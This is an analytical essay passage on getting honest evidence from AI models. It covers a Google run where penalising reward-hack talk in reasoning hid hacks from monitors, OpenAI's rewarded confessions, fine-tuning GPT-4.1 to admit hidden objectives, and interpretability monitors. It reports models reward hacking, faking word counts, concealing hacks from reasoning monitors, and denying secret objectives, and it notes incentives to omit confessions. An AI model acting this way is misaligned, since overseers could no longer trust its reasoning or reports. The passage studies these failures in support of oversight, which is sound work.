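Developers can lose this evidence by punishing a model for providing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task.

According to Google's report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Over the same period, features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

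If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that went unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

The model could have produced these figures without deciding to hide anything. Training penalised sentences about shortcuts, so they became less likely, but the shortcuts themselves continued. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer shown to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

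The same could happen with questionnaires. Suppose a developer asks a model whether it ever misleads users, retrains it whenever it says yes, and stops when it says no. The final "no" shows that the retraining changed the answer, but the developer has lost a possible way to tell whether the behaviour changed too.

### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI has tried the opposite approach and rewarded models for admitting misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The procedure has four steps:

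1. The model answers a user's request, and the usual reward scores that answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. A further message asks the model for a confession about the answer it has just given.
3. The model lists the instructions, stated or implied, that the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
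4. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the original answer.

This is meant to remove what a model would gain in training by hiding a fault. A model that cheated keeps any reward it got from cheating and receives additional reward for admitting it.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, apparently to satisfy whoever was grading, but the counts were wrong. In the published version, the third sentence is labelled "12" but has 20 words. In its confession, the model reported that it hadn't met the requirement.

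OpenAI's headline result is that the rate of "false negatives" was only 4.4%, averaged over tests designed to provoke misconduct. This is the share of all cases in which the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess. It is easy to misread as the share of misconduct that goes unconfessed, which is the 4.4% divided by the share of cases involving misconduct:

| Share of cases with misconduct | Share of misconduct that goes unconfessed |
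|---|---|
| 50% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 4.4% | 100% |

A model that misbehaved in 4.4% of cases and never admitted it would produce the same headline figure. This model clearly did not behave that way, since OpenAI reports that it was very likely to confess when it misbehaved. But a developer who wants to know how far to trust a clean confession needs the right-hand column for each test separately, because an average can hide a test where the model rarely confesses.

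The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which got worse by a stricter standard. Its confessions became more accurate, even though it could have exploited the grader there too, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures. OpenAI suggests that a true account with supporting evidence is easier to produce than an invented one that will convince the grader.

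This explanation depends on the grader being able to tell honest confessions from dishonest ones. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement in a subtle way. The grader has a 2% chance of noticing if the confession omits the tampering, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession wrong if it explains the tampering. If the grader gives full marks to any confession it accepts, omission scores 98% on average and honesty 95%, so training would favour omission. A model could also confess to several trivial faults and leave out the serious one. Confessions should therefore work best for misconduct that is obvious once someone points it out, like a wrong word count.

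OpenAI says most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Rewarding honesty can't fix these misses, because a model can't confess to an error it hasn't detected.

The protection also applies only to the reward. If a developer uses confessions to decide which models to retrain or withdraw, admitting a fault has consequences again, and a model that can work this out may have a reason not to confess.

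### Practising on small mistakes

Another method uses harmless examples to teach models to admit their errors. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each, the model answered a factual question, and half of these answers were wrong. The model then said truthfully whether its answer was right.

The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with an objective it was told to keep confidential, such as booking every flight with one airline even though it cost far more. When they questioned it afterwards, the ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and when there was no secret objective, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

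The objective was written in the prompt, so the ordinary model's denials can't have been due to ignorance. Its instructions called for these false statements, and a small amount of training on trivia was enough to stop them. This is encouraging for cases where a model withholds relevant information it has. Li and colleagues caution that the method may not work for objectives a model picked up in training, since it might be unable to put those into words.

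The fine-tuned model may be more candid partly because it is less likely to follow system prompts. Admitting the secret meant ignoring the system prompt, and when a system prompt conflicted with a user's request, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72% before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause of the added candour.

Questions about harm also worked less well than questions about hidden objectives, partly because some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training has made models reluctant to call themselves "harmful" or "unsafe". If so, the treatment meant to reduce lying did not remove that reluctance. An evaluator may do better to ask whether a model followed its instructions than whether it did harm.

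### From admissions to forecasts

The main objection to using either method for prediction is that admitting a past act is different from forecasting a future one. OpenAI's model reports on an answer that is still in its context, and another model could count the words in that letter just as well. Li and colleagues' model reports objectives that it can read in its prompt. It carried them out in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and its admissions didn't depend on whether it had succeeded. Neither experiment included a question about how often a model would misbehave in future conversations, which is the kind of question Blandfort and Pawar's models answered so poorly.

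Honest confessions could still improve forecasts by providing a better record of the model's behaviour. A developer could collect confessions from many real conversations and use them to estimate the true rate of misconduct. If c is the share of all answers that the model confesses to, s the share of misconduct that it confesses to, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly confesses to, the true rate is (c − f)/(s − f). For example, if c is 6%, s is 80% and f is 2%, the rate is .04/.78, or about 5.1%. This is an outside forecast for similar conversations, although it uses the model's confessions as data. The developer has to estimate s and f from cases where the truth is known, and they may differ for misconduct that nobody has thought to test.

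An independent check would make models' confessions more trustworthy, as a urine test does for arrestees' accounts of their drug use. People may be more candid if they merely believe there is a check, as the bogus pipeline experiments showed. But deceiving models about whether there is a check would be a poor long-term plan if they learn of the deception from published accounts.

Monitors that read a model's internal activity are one possible check. They don't depend on what the model writes, so they might catch a shortcut that it has learned to leave out. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text on its models in production, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They would also be more useful for detecting what a model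 is doing now than for predicting what it will do, since similar tools gave no advantage in predicting behaviour in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment.
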